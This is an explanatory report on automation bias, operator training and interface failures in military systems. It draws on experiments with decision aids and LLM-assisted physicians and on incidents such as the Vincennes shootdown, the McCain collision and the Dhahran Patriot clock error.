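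Skill at the task is a strong rival explanation. Guessing between two answers scores 50 per cent on average, and the public scored 52 per cent even with unlimited time and feedback. A person close to guessing loses little by taking advice, so it seems harsh to call that misplaced trust. The researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five rounds give only a rough measure of ability. Motivation could also matter, since cadets expect to use such systems in their careers and so had more reason to care than the public did.

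Other limits make it hard to apply the result to an operations room. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, and those who did may have been more conscientious than the rest. Their error rate is based on only 20 mistakes. The experiment could detect only errors of commission, because it never gave participants a chance to notice something the adviser had missed. The experiment took a median of 12 minutes, and nobody was tired, frightened or responsible for a real aircraft.

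The same academy could easily run a better test. Instructors could teach the AI lessons to a randomly chosen half of a class, test everyone, and then teach the other half.

### A little knowledge

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), the survey that supplied the public group, gives reason for caution about short courses. Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults and scored each one's AI background from quiz answers, exposure to the subject and experience with the technology. They expected people who knew nothing about AI to distrust it and people who knew a little to trust it too much, a beginner's overconfidence that psychologists call the Dunning-Kruger effect.

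The results followed that shape. People with the least AI background had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The figure rose to 25 per cent at a moderate level and fell to 16 per cent at the highest. If background causes the difference, an introductory course could make a soldier who knew nothing about AI more willing to defer to it. Reliance peaked close to the average respondent's score, so a course would have to go well beyond common knowledge before reliance began to fall.

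There are two reasons to be careful with this. First, people weren't assigned to different levels of knowledge, and those who know a lot about AI differ from others in many ways. Second, switching isn't an error in itself, since the advice was often right. A figure in the paper's appendix is more direct evidence on calibration. It shows how often people who did poorly in practice ended up with the right answer when they switched, in either direction. That share rose from about 50 per cent among those with the least AI background to nearly 70 per cent among those with the most. People who switched with no idea whether the advice was good would be expected to be right roughly half the time. So deep knowledge may well improve judgement, but few respondents had it.

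In the West Point study, Kahn and colleagues tested for a steady rise or fall in errors as AI background increased. That test can miss an effect that first rises and then falls, as this curve does, so their failure to find a link doesn't rule one out.

Skill at identifying aircraft also seems to have affected how often people switched their answers after AI advice. People who got every practice round right switched 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent of those who got none right. The best performers switched more often for a well-tested AI (about 20 per cent) than for one still in testing (16 per cent), while the worst did not make this distinction. Cadets and the public differed in the same way, so the cadets' apparent discernment about testing may have come from their skill at recognising aircraft, with their AI education adding little.

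### Practising with an aid that fails

Researchers at the Berlin Institute of Technology have tested a more specific kind of training, in which people practise with an automated aid that is sometimes wrong. In their simulation, a spacecraft's life-support system runs by itself until something breaks. The aid then raises an alarm, diagnoses the fault and suggests a repair. The operator can check the diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs, and also has two small side tasks. Participants were engineering students who had first spent about four hours learning the system and finding faults by hand, so they knew enough to catch the aid's mistakes.

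In a 2008 experiment described in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey warned all 24 students that a diagnostic aid could fail. For half of them, the aid also missed two of the ten faults during training, and the experimenter told them afterwards how many they had caught. In the test that followed, the aid missed two faults and then misdiagnosed another.

Two years later, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey ran a similar test with 88 students in *Misuse of automation*. They too warned everyone. For half the students, the aid then gave a wrong diagnosis at the start of the working session and correctly diagnosed either 5 or 20 faults before making another mistake.

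| Failure that students met beforehand | Failure in the test | Error rate, warning only | Error rate, warning and experience |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missed alarms | First missed alarm | 80% | 18% |
| Missed alarms | Second missed alarm | 22% | 18% |
| Missed alarms | Wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |
| Wrong diagnosis | Wrong diagnosis | 20% | 5% |

Warnings alone did little. Four in five of the students who had only been told that the aid might fail missed the first fault it didn't report. They learned more from experiencing that one failure, after which they did almost as well as the other students. Students can learn this safely in a life-support simulation, but an air defence crew that learns it from the first missile its system fails to detect may not survive.

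Experiencing one kind of failure helped students only against that kind. Those who had experienced missed alarms watched the system more closely during quiet periods but were no more likely to check a diagnosis. Bahner and colleagues report that in an earlier experiment by the Berlin group, students who had experienced wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not watch more closely when the aid was silent. Bahner and colleagues recommend that training include failures of every function the aid performs. For a Patriot crew, that would mean practising with friendly aircraft that the computer misidentifies as missiles and, separately, with missiles that it doesn't show at all.

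This also explains why the two experiments seem to disagree about wrong advice. The 2008 training had no effect on whether people followed wrong advice because it contained only missed alarms. When students had already met a wrong diagnosis, the share who followed a later one fell from 9 in 44 to 2 in 44. There were only 11 errors in total, so the size of that improvement is uncertain.

One early failure changed students' behaviour for longer than it changed their stated trust in the aid. Their trust fell sharply and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Even as it recovered, they kept looking at 97 per cent of the information they needed to verify each diagnosis, compared with 92 per cent for the other students. An instructor who measured only trainees' stated trust in a system would have missed this difference.

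Operators who check an aid's diagnosis can still follow it when it is wrong. Of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, six had not looked at all the information they needed. Four had looked at all of it but could not correctly recall what they had seen, which Reichenbach and colleagues call "looking-but-not-seeing". One knew that the evidence contradicted the aid's diagnosis but followed the aid anyway. A checklist that makes operators open the right screens would have helped only the first six, because the other five had already opened them.

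Neither experiment reports how often students rejected a correct diagnosis, which is a serious gap. In the earlier example of 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong, experience of a failure would reduce the number of wrong recommendations accepted from about ten to two at the Berlin rates. But if it also made operators more suspicious in general, and they rejected one more in every hundred of the 950 correct recommendations, they would reject nine or ten more correct ones while accepting eight fewer wrong ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of error does. The students who had met a failure took no longer to decide, which is mildly reassuring because it suggests that they had not become generally hesitant.

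### Can training prevent automation bias at all?

The most cited review of the subject, Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), concluded that automation bias affects both novices and experts and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". It also found that simple practice does not overcome complacency.

If "prevented" means eliminated, the Berlin results agree with them, because two students still followed the wrong diagnosis after having seen the aid fail. If it means that training can't reduce the error, the 2010 experiment, which Manzey co-authored, is evidence against it. The finding about simple practice is easier to accept, because each correct answer from a working aid teaches the operator that checking was a waste of effort, so ordinary practice can make complacency worse. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance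 Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, found that failures affect people's reliance more strongly than successes do, which is why one well-timed failure can reduce complacency when hours of smooth running cannot.

Expertise in the task did not protect professional pilots from following a decision aid when it was wrong, in a 2001 experiment by Sarter and Schroeder that Manzey and colleagues describe. The pilots had to deal with ice on their aircraft. Those with the aid made more correct decisions than unaided pilots when the aid was right, and did worse than unaided pilots when it was wrong. Mostly they had followed the aid even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it.

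The most recent tests were on doctors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that ran in Pakistan between June and August 2025. Its 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on what language models (the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations if they wished. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 per cent for the group given sound advice. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

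So 20 hours of training that covered critical evaluation did not fully protect these doctors from bad advice. The trial had no untrained group, however, so it can't show whether the training reduced the gap. Some of the 14 points may also reflect the benefit of the correct advice given to the comparison group, rather than harm from the bad advice. Measuring that harm would have required a third group working without any AI. The pilot experiment had such a group, which makes it better evidence of harm, although it is much older.

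*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a second trial, which tested a remedy. Seventy-two AI-trained physicians received six cases with recommendations from a newer version of ChatGPT, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating and a coloured traffic light based on the judgement of three different language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher, with a confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9. Since both groups had already had AI training, the improvement came from the added information on the screen. However, if all three models shared ChatGPT's mistake, the traffic light could turn green beside a wrong answer.

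### Too little reliance

Almost all of this research concerns people who trust a machine too much. Much less of it examines how to train people not to reject a machine when it is right, and the West Point figures on that question are unreliable.

Some under-reliance is a reasonable response to a badly tuned system. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) observed in *Humans and Automation* that people commonly stop using automation because of false alarms, which designers often cause by ignoring how rare the real event is. Patriot crews faced the same problem in 2003, when there were thousands of friendly flights for every missile they engaged. Operators who learn to discount an alarm that is usually false are judging it fairly accurately, so teaching them to trust it more would be a mistake. The remedy is to fix the alarm or give them a quick way to check it.

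Where a machine does a task better than a person, armed forces can sometimes make it a rule to leave the task to the machine. Kahn gives the example of F/A-18 pilots being launched by catapult from an aircraft carrier. Under the Navy's manual, they keep their hands off the control stick and watch closely, because the flight computer sets the angle more safely than they can. The rule works because catapult launches are nearly the same every time. Nobody could write an equally simple rule for a radar track that might be a missile or a friendly jet, so the operator still has to judge which it is.

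### Does calibration survive combat?

No experiment described here tested the third premise in conditions close to combat. The nearest evidence comes from the harder rounds in Horowitz and Kahn's survey, where people had less information and changed their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often. Some of these changes were reasonable, since people could not always check the advice themselves. Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for an operator's attention, and a crew under attack has many manual tasks.

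Stress does not always push people towards the machine. By Kahn and colleagues' account, the crew of the Vincennes was under extreme stress when it overrode the machine's correct identification. Training that taught only suspicion of the machine could therefore prevent an error like the Tornado shootdown but make one like the Vincennes crew's more likely.

### What kinds of training have worked

Practice with realistic failures has the best experimental support. It has reduced both errors of omission and errors of commission, but each only when trainees had practised with that kind of failure. The effect lasted for the full length of the experiments, 100 minutes in one and about two hours in the other. The studies did not retest trainees weeks or months later, so they don't show how often a crew would need to repeat the practice.

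Warnings that a system might fail have had little effect without that experience. General education about AI may help if it goes deep enough, but no study has isolated its effect, and Horowitz and Kahn's curve suggests that a shallow course could do harm. People who are skilled at the underlying task tend to use advice more selectively, although Sarter and Schroeder's pilots show that skill is not enough. No training method for algorithm aversion has comparable support.

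An air defence school could apply these findings by adding false missile labels and missing tracks to its simulator sessions, among a much larger number of correct ones. Instructors would have to count good recommendations rejected as well as bad ones accepted, and keep changing the failures so that trainees could not learn to predict them. The school could test the same crews again without warning after a month to see how much of the improvement remained.

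## Interfaces that trained people misread

An air defence school can plant false labels in its simulator, but trainees learn to catch them only if the screen lets them tell false labels from true ones. Several military systems have held the correct information and still led trained crews to misread the situation.

In an interface failure, the information or control is available, but the person cannot find, read or use it correctly in the time allowed. The false missile that led to the loss of the F/A-18 in 2003 does not fit this definition, because nothing on the Patriot screens would have shown that it was false. The order to bring the launchers to ready comes closer to fitting, since the director could have known which mode the batteries were in.

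### How a working display misleads

The director's mistake was a case of mode confusion, in which a person believes a system is in one mode when it is in another, so a familiar action has an unexpected effect. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute UNIDIR, describes the same mistake in early research on automated cars. That research found a danger zone between partial and high automation, where drivers crashed because they thought the car was doing more of the driving than it was.

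These drivers had a faulty mental model of the system. A mental model is the understanding a person uses to predict what a system will do next. People build mental models from training, from what the screen shows them and from older equipment, and they tend to carry over habits from that equipment. A faulty model can last for months because in routine use it often leads to the same predictions as a correct one.

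Workload affects how much of a display people read. Suppose a console shows an aircraft's altitude as a single number. To tell whether the aircraft is climbing, the operator has to read the number, remember it, wait and read it again. That is easy when there is little else to do, but an operator with four other things to watch may never take the second reading. An upward arrow would show the climb at a glance.

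Poorly explained alerts cause a different problem. If a screen shows "hostile" without giving the reasons, the crew has nothing to check, and a mistaken alert can spread through an operations room as easily as a correct one.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civilian and military aircraft shared. Seven minutes later two of the ship's missiles hit the airliner, killing all 290 people aboard.

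The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) could compare the crew's memories with tapes from the ship's Aegis system, which had recorded the aircraft's track and every button the operators pressed.

| | What Aegis recorded | What the crew reported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Altitude | Climbing throughout, 12,950 feet at launch | Descending, 7,800 feet |
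| Speed | 385 knots at launch | 445 knots |
| IFF reply | A code that any aircraft can send | A military code linked to Iranian F-14s |
| Path | Inside its airway, 3.4 nautical miles from the centre line | Off its route and moving to attack |
| Type | None, since Aegis could not identify aircraft types | F-14 fighter |

The first misreading led to the F-14 label. An identification supervisor selected the aircraft on a console as it left Bandar Abbas and sent an IFF challenge. The selected symbol moved with the aircraft, but the zone from which the console collected replies had to be moved by hand, and the supervisor left it over the airfield for almost 90 seconds. Atmospheric conditions were carrying radio signals unusually far that day, and the investigators thought a military aircraft on the ground could have answered. The supervisor announced an F-14, and another operator attached that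 label to the track on the ship's large screens. One of those screens also showed the 20-mile-wide airway as a single line, so an airliner well inside it could look off course.

The large screens used by the captain and his senior officers could not show altitude in real time. Altitude appeared only as a number on a small read-out at each console. When the airliner was less than 15 miles away, the sailor coordinating track information began reporting that it was descending, although the read-out at the sailor's console would have shown it climbing. The captain's air defence adviser, an experienced officer, sat directly in front of a console but passed the reports on without checking it. The adviser said afterwards, "Data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people."

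The official explanation includes both stress and display layout. The ship was heeling in a full-rudder turn at 30 knots, its guns were firing and loose gear was falling in the operations room. A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, who reached Bahrain after the formal hearing had closed, suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a sailor convinced that an F-14 was attacking unconsciously distorted the data to fit that belief. The investigators also thought it possible that the sailor called out ranges, which fall as an aircraft approaches, and listeners took them for altitudes, or that the sailor confused the two numbers on the read-out. Some of the testimony was certainly unreliable. One supervisor remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which the airliner reached 33 seconds after the first missile hit, as the wreck fell.

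Bode and Watts follow later writers in blaming a change of track number. Aegis first assigned the airliner 4474, then changed it to 4131 and gave 4474 to a US Navy aircraft. The investigators ruled out the possibility that two aircraft shared a number in the data link between ships, but their timeline shows that one operator called up 4474 about two minutes before launch and got an aircraft 110 miles away, flying at 448 knots. That might explain the wrong speed, though the operator looked at it for only five seconds.

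The inquiry's findings also fit poorly with two standard readings of the case. Kahn and colleagues treat it as algorithm aversion, but Aegis never identified the plane as an airliner, so the crew had no such identification to overrule. Puscas attributes it partly to too much trust in Aegis, but the crew mostly trusted what they heard from one another over the data. Puscas also says the airliner was moving away from the ship, when the tapes show it approaching.

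A better-trained crew on the same consoles would probably have noticed that the aircraft was climbing. The officers who reviewed the case disagreed about whether the captain would then have held fire. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought altitude alone was unlikely to have decided it, because an unidentified aircraft from a military airfield was still closing on the ship and ignoring warnings. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the final report of a descent "may have been pivotal". The captain of the USS Sides, a frigate about 18 miles away, noted an altitude of 11,000 feet and judged the aircraft harmless, but his ship was not in a gunfight and the aircraft was not flying towards it.

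The same crew with a better interface would have had a better chance, mainly because of the IFF console. Had the reply zone moved with the symbol, as the investigators recommended, the F-14 label would probably never have appeared, and the crew interpreted everything afterwards in the light of that label. Showing altitude on the large screens would have helped less reliably, since the captain was using his for the gunboats. (Crowe maintained that the aircraft would have stayed "assumed hostile" even without the F-14 label, so neither change guarantees a different outcome.)

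The investigators found the crew adequately trained except in one air defence post, and described Aegis as "excellent" because it had functioned as designed. They still recommended changes to the displays and the training, including exercises with drones flying like airliners. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, the defence secretary promised modified displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators.

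### USS John S. McCain, 2017

The McCain collision is a very clear example of mode confusion, though it involved a ship's steering and not a weapon. Civilian investigators examined the crew's training and the equipment's design separately. On 21 August 2017 the destroyer was overtaking a tanker, the Alnic MC, in the Singapore Strait. The captain ordered the helmsman to keep the steering and hand control of speed to a second sailor at a neighbouring touchscreen console, the lee helm. Somebody also moved the steering there. Soule, a blogger who summarises the investigation, says it remains unclear who did, because both sailors making the transfer said they were moving only the speed control.

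The steering was in "backup manual" mode. A Navy report quoted in Paradies (2017) explains that in this mode, someone at any other station could take control without the helmsman's agreement. The helmsman could no longer steer, and the crew believed the steering had failed.

The throttles added to the confusion. The crew had to transfer the ship's two propeller shafts one at a time, according to a post in *Navy Reverting DDGs Back to Physical Throttles, After Fleet Rejects Touchscreen Controls*, and the two ended up at different settings, which helped push the ship off course. An emergency station at the stern then took over the steering, and the rudder swung hard left. The collision killed ten sailors. The Naval Safety Command's *TDINSH USS John S McCain Collision 21Aug17* puts it five minutes after the captain's order and confirms that neither steering nor propulsion had broken down.

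The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, concluded in *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* that the probable cause was the Navy's lack of effective oversight, which led to insufficient training and inadequate bridge procedures. The steering mode and the crew's loss of awareness contributed. The board's findings, which PassageMaker reproduces, add that the touchscreen design "increased the likelihood of the operator errors" and that the written procedures on the bridge did not explain how to transfer control. According to Soule, sailors could also qualify without demonstrating a transfer. TechSpot's *The US Navy is replacing touchscreen controls with mechanical versions* reports that the board found misunderstandings among other members of the ship's permanent crew, so the accident cannot be explained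 by one sailor's carelessness.

A better-trained crew would very probably have avoided the collision with the same touchscreens. Sailors who understood backup manual mode would have checked which station had the steering and taken it back. Even after the first mistake, investigators concluded, the crew could still have avoided the tanker 30 seconds before impact, according to the Washington Examiner's *'30 seconds'*. gCaptain points out that the system had run for years without a major incident, but that record is weaker evidence of skill than it looks, because a crew that loses track of its steering in open water will usually regain control before hitting anything.

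A better interface would probably also have kept the same crew safe, and the ship already had part of one in its computer-assisted steering modes, which did not let a station take control unilaterally. The board recommended that destroyers use these modes and that helm crews demonstrate proficiency in every function, including transfers of control, according to Maritime Professional's *NTSB Weighs in on McCain Collision*.

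The Navy's best-known remedy was to bring back physical throttles, starting with the USS Ramage in summer 2020. A Navy spokeswoman told Task & Purpose that the levers would complement the touchscreens, though some headlines said they would replace them. Anyone on the bridge can see at a glance when two levers are out of line. However, levers for speed do not address the unnoticed transfer of steering that started the trouble, so crews still need the safer mode and the practice.

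### Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, 2020

On 8 January 2020, hours after Iran fired missiles at bases housing American troops in Iraq, an Iranian Tor-M1 air defence unit shot down a Ukrainian airliner that had just left Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. Iranian officials first denied that a missile had hit the plane, then blamed human error.

Iran's civil aviation authority later explained that the crew had moved the unit and failed to realign its radar with north, so the bearings on its display were wrong by more than 100 degrees. An airliner climbing away from the airport could therefore have appeared to be coming from somewhere else. The operator reported a target, got no reply and fired without permission. Bode and Watts describe similar communication problems and say the operator had about ten seconds to interpret the data. The unit also had no connection to a wider picture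 of air traffic, and its crew had heard several times that cruise missiles were on the way.

There are good reasons to doubt that misalignment fully explains the launch. Iran was investigating its own armed forces, and Canada's transport safety board objected that the final report did not explain the underlying reasons for the launch. One expert whom Bode and Watts cite thought that the flight's speed, altitude and position in a civilian corridor should have identified it as an airliner. A misaligned radar would have misled the operator about the flight's position, but not its speed or altitude, and an object climbing steadily through several thousand feet doesn't look much like a cruise missile, which normally flies low.

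If Iran's account is right, the display did not show the true bearing, and the interface's only failure was that it did not make the misalignment obvious. A better-trained crew would have realigned the radar after the move and checked it, for example by confirming that departing airliners appeared where the airport was, and probably would not have fired. A display that locked until somebody confirmed the alignment would have prevented the bearing error even with the actual crew, and a feed of civilian flights would have helped more. But frightened people with ten seconds to decide might still have fired at a correctly placed symbol. Closing the airspace would have protected Flight 752 regardless of the crew's actions or the display's design.

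### What machine learning adds

An instructor can teach a Patriot crew that the system may label a steep, fast, silent track as a missile, because engineers wrote that rule. A classifier that learned from examples has no such list of rules to teach. Puscas notes that even developers often struggle to understand how such systems change internally. Operators therefore have to study examples to learn when the classifier tends to fail. If the system keeps learning in the field, it may start to fail in different situations from the version they trained on.

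Designers often show a confidence score. Puscas describes a screen that gives an 87 per cent probability that something is a legitimate target, and asks whether that is enough to attack, what the other 13 per cent means, and whether the screen should say "13 per cent uncertain" instead.

Even a well-calibrated score can be badly wrong in a new place. If testers calibrated it on images in which half the vehicles were targets, a score of 87 per cent means that a vehicle is 0.87/0.13, or about 6.7, times as likely to be a target as something else. In an area where only one vehicle in 20 is a target, the odds before anyone looks at the image are 1 to 19. The same score raises them to 6.7 to 19, a probability of about 26 per cent, although the screen still shows 87. To correct for this, the operator has to know what mix of vehicles the testers used and roughly how common targets are in the area,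 and the display is unlikely to show either figure.

Explanation displays are meant to show why a system reached its output. One popular technique, LIME, alters parts of the input, records how the output changes and lists the features that mattered most. Puscas distinguishes these after-the-fact explanations from transparency, which shows what the system is doing as it happens and is arguably more useful in combat. In some studies, showing people a system's uncertainty improved their performance, including when they had to take over from it.

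The drawbacks are serious for a crew under attack. Puscas finds that mostly only machine-learning experts can follow the more elaborate dashboards, and that LIME is sometimes unreliable. Explanations take time to read, and they can strengthen a faulty mental model or lead someone to accept an output that needed checking. An experienced officer on the Vincennes did not look at an accurate read-out, and a crew could easily overlook a dashboard too. The traffic lights in Qazi and colleagues' trial did help physicians, but those physicians were not under attack.

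For these reasons Puscas expects training demands to rise as weapons gain more AI. Operators will have to learn the system's limits, which tasks remain theirs and how to interpret its explanations, and then relearn some of this when the system changes. They will need longer courses, more frequent updates and practice together with the machine, which one expert compared to the way surgical teams train. The forecast is based on published research and interviews with eight experts, not on trials with weapon crews. It is plausible, but good design can also reduce the training operators need. When researchers found that operators of reconnaissance drones wanted to "fly the camera", designers built controls that spared them from managing the aircraft's roll, pitch and yaw.

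### Redesign before retraining?

The Vincennes case is the best argument for changing the interface first. The air defence adviser was qualified and experienced, and the correct altitude was on the officer's console. It is hard to imagine a course that would reliably make someone look down at it while guns were firing and a colleague was shouting. When several trained people misread the same display in the same way, the display is an obvious possible cause, although people who trained together may also share a misconception. In the McCain case, investigators found fault with both the interface and the training.

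The counterargument is that no interface removes the need for skill. Puscas reports that many specialists in cognitive engineering think a well-designed screen merely hides a system's complexity from the user, rather than making the system simple. The Vincennes crew also needed knowledge that had nothing to do with the display. They had to understand that radio silence proved very little, since an airliner's pilots, busy with take-off and air traffic control, were probably not listening to the emergency frequency.

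When investigators can identify which part of an interface people misread, fixing it is usually a better use of resources, but it is slow. The date the Navy set for its first new throttles was nearly three years after the McCain collision. Until a ship gets the new equipment, its crew has to use the old screens, and a sailor who can explain what backup manual mode does is much safer than one who has only attended the course.

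## What designers must know, and the faults that follow when they do not

The consoles aboard the Vincennes showed altitude only as a number. In the mid-1970s Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, the main contractor for Aegis, had argued that the display should show how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing. He had served in the Vietnam War on ships with forerunners of the system. "I wound up literally screaming at my boss," Jaffe recalls in Ding's *Machine Failing*, a study of how software contributes to military accidents, but the Navy got consoles without the indicator.

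To avoid faults like this, designers need three kinds of knowledge:

- the technology, including what happens to a small error when software runs for days or the data change
- the users' work, including how long they run the system, what else they are doing and how they act on what it shows
- the limits within which somebody has tested the system, and what is likely to happen outside them

Jaffe understood the users' work but could not get RCA to act on what he knew, so a team can build in a fault even when one of its members foresees it.

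Good programmers can still produce little of value if they don't know the users' work. The US Army and Marine Corps plan and direct artillery fire with AFATDS, a program of more than 8 million lines of code. The National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025) describes the Army's attempt to rewrite AFATDS in a newer programming language. The Army chose contractors for their technical skill and gave too little weight to knowledge of artillery. It has spent more than $100 million with few tangible results.

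A system's limits can stay hidden for years if no one tests them. *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?* (Wood, 2023) describes how the computers on six F-22 fighters crashed in February 2007 as the aircraft crossed the international date line over the Pacific. The pilots lost navigation, fuel systems and some communications, but got home. Some of the code apparently could not handle the sudden change of date. Simulating the crossing on the ground would probably have exposed the fault.

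### The Patriot failure at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, in the last days of the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. The Patriot battery guarding the nearby air base never fired at it. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, traces the failure to how the battery's computer handled time.

When a Patriot radar detects something that resembles a Scud, the computer uses the object's speed and the time to predict where it should be a moment later. The computer then examines only the range gate, a small region around that point. If the object appears inside the gate, the computer confirms it as a Scud and tracks it.

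The Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, so the computer had to multiply the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 has endless digits, just as one third does in decimal. The computer's registers held only 24 bits and cut off the rest. The computer scientist Robert Skeel worked out that the stored value was 0.1 × (1 − 2⁻²⁰), about one part in a million too small. The rest is multiplication:

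- error per tick = 0.1 × 2⁻²⁰ ≈ 0.000000095 seconds
- ticks in 100 hours = 100 × 3,600 × 10 = 3,600,000
- total error ≈ 0.343 seconds

The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours. The first three columns below are GAO's calculations. The last column extends Israeli measurements of a 20 per cent shift after eight hours.

| Hours running | Error in time (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) | Shift as a share of the gate |
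| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 2.5% |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 20% |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 50% |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 120% |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 250% |

Patriot officials told GAO that the system could not track a Scud once the shift reached 50 per cent. By that measure, the Dhahran battery had been unable to do its job for more than three days. (The figure of 687 metres implies a Scud flying at about 2,000 metres a second. At the speed GAO gives elsewhere, 3,750 miles an hour, the shift would be about 575 metres, which is still far too large.)

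In *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (1992), Skeel noticed a puzzle in this explanation. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, not on the total time since the computer started. If both times are too small by the same proportion, nearly all of the error disappears when the computer subtracts one from the other. For pulses one second apart, the remaining error would be about a millionth of a second, in which a Scud moves roughly two millimetres.

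According to Skeel, programmers had recently written a more accurate routine for converting the time, to cope with fast ballistic missiles. The program needed the routine at about half a dozen points, but they inserted it at only some of them. The computer therefore subtracted a less accurate time from a more accurate one, and the error no longer cancelled. This explains why such a tiny rounding error mattered, though GAO does not mention it and Skeel does not say who supplied the information. Correcting the fault required knowledge of the technology, in particular of how every part of a 20-year-old program used the time.

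The designers had also expected different conditions. They built Patriot to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about twice the speed of sound, and expected a battery to run for only a few hours before moving to avoid detection. A battery used that way would have had little trouble even with the incomplete correction, because after four hours the gate would have been only about 9 metres off for a target at twice the speed of sound. In the Gulf, batteries stayed in fixed positions for days and faced missiles more than twice as fast as that.

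### A warning with no number in it

The Army learned of the problem two weeks before the attack. Israeli commanders had attached data recorders to their Patriots, which American commanders refused to do because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. On 11 February, the Israeli data reached the Patriot Project Office in Alabama. Its staff assumed other users didn't run their batteries for eight hours at a time, but they confirmed the loss of accuracy and released corrected software on 16 February.

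On 21 February the office told Patriot users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, and that new software was on its way. It did not specify a number of hours, because officials presumed that nobody would run a battery long enough to lose targets.

A crew at Dhahran whose computer had been running for 60 hours could not have known whether the message applied to it. The crew might reasonably have taken a shift in the gate to mean slightly worse accuracy until the update came, not total failure. The message also left out the remedy, which was to switch the computer off and on. That took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero.

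The project office had the data to calculate how long a battery could run before tracking failed. If the gate shifts by 20 per cent in eight hours and tracking fails at a shift of 50 per cent, the limit is 8 × 50/20 = 20 hours. GAO found that Army officials never used the Israeli data to work this out. If crews had been told to restart the system every eight hours, each battery would have been out of action for about 0.3 per cent of the time, and the six batteries around Dhahran could have taken turns. The corrected software arrived on 26 February, the day after the Scud hit.

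Better operator training could have done little here, because nobody had told the instructors about the limit either. A working range gate might not have saved the soldiers, given the doubts about how many Scuds Patriot hit in that war.

### Do accidents begin in software development?

Two theories have dominated the study of accidents like these. Normal accident theory attributes them to systems that are both complex, so that their parts interact in ways nobody expects, and tightly coupled, so that a small problem spreads before anyone can stop it. Such a system needs central control because it is tightly coupled, but it also needs people on the spot who understand it to make decisions, because it is complex. No organisation can fully meet both needs, so some accidents are unavoidable. In 1979, for example, training data in American missile-warning computers coincided with a momentary circuit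 failure and produced a false report of a major Soviet attack.

High-reliability theorists are more hopeful. They studied organisations with excellent safety records, including the US Navy's aircraft carriers and nuclear submarines, and found that these organisations defer to experienced people on the front line, learn from small failures and move authority up or down as the situation requires.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, objects that both theories focus on what happens after armed forces receive a system. One study that Ding cites found that the early concept stage of military aviation projects accounts for 70 to 90 per cent of safety-related decisions. Ding's alternative, software development lifecycle theory, starts at that stage. Under the waterfall process that Hawley described, contractors write most of the software and users see it only near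 the end. Ding argues that this leads to accidents because designers build confusing interfaces and miss hazards that users would have pointed out, and because faults cost too much to fix by the time users report them.

Ding tests the theory by tracing the history of four systems and looking for evidence that the older theories would not predict. A fault would be strong evidence for the theory if people knew about it, it did not make the system more complex, and training could not have removed it. Ding also asks whether the development process created the complexity or the poorly prepared crews that the older theories identify as causes.

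The Vincennes case is the most detailed. According to Jaffe, RCA sent the Navy a requirements document, and the Navy responded with one meeting that lasted a few hours. From interviews conducted before the shootdown, government auditors found that test crews could work out the direction, timing and type of the simulated threats. The official inquiry mentions the captain more than 70 times but does not mention RCA. Ding finds similar neglect of users behind the 2003 Patriot shootdowns and in the design of the John S. McCain's helm. The helm's designers did not consult the Navy's own human factors specialists.

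The fourth case is a success. Kessel Run, a US Air Force software unit, built the tool that scheduled flights during the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021, when the military flew out more than 120,000 people. The unit develops software in short cycles and consults users throughout. The tool began to fail when there were more flights than it could handle, and within 12 hours the team had made several fixes with advice from the tool's users.

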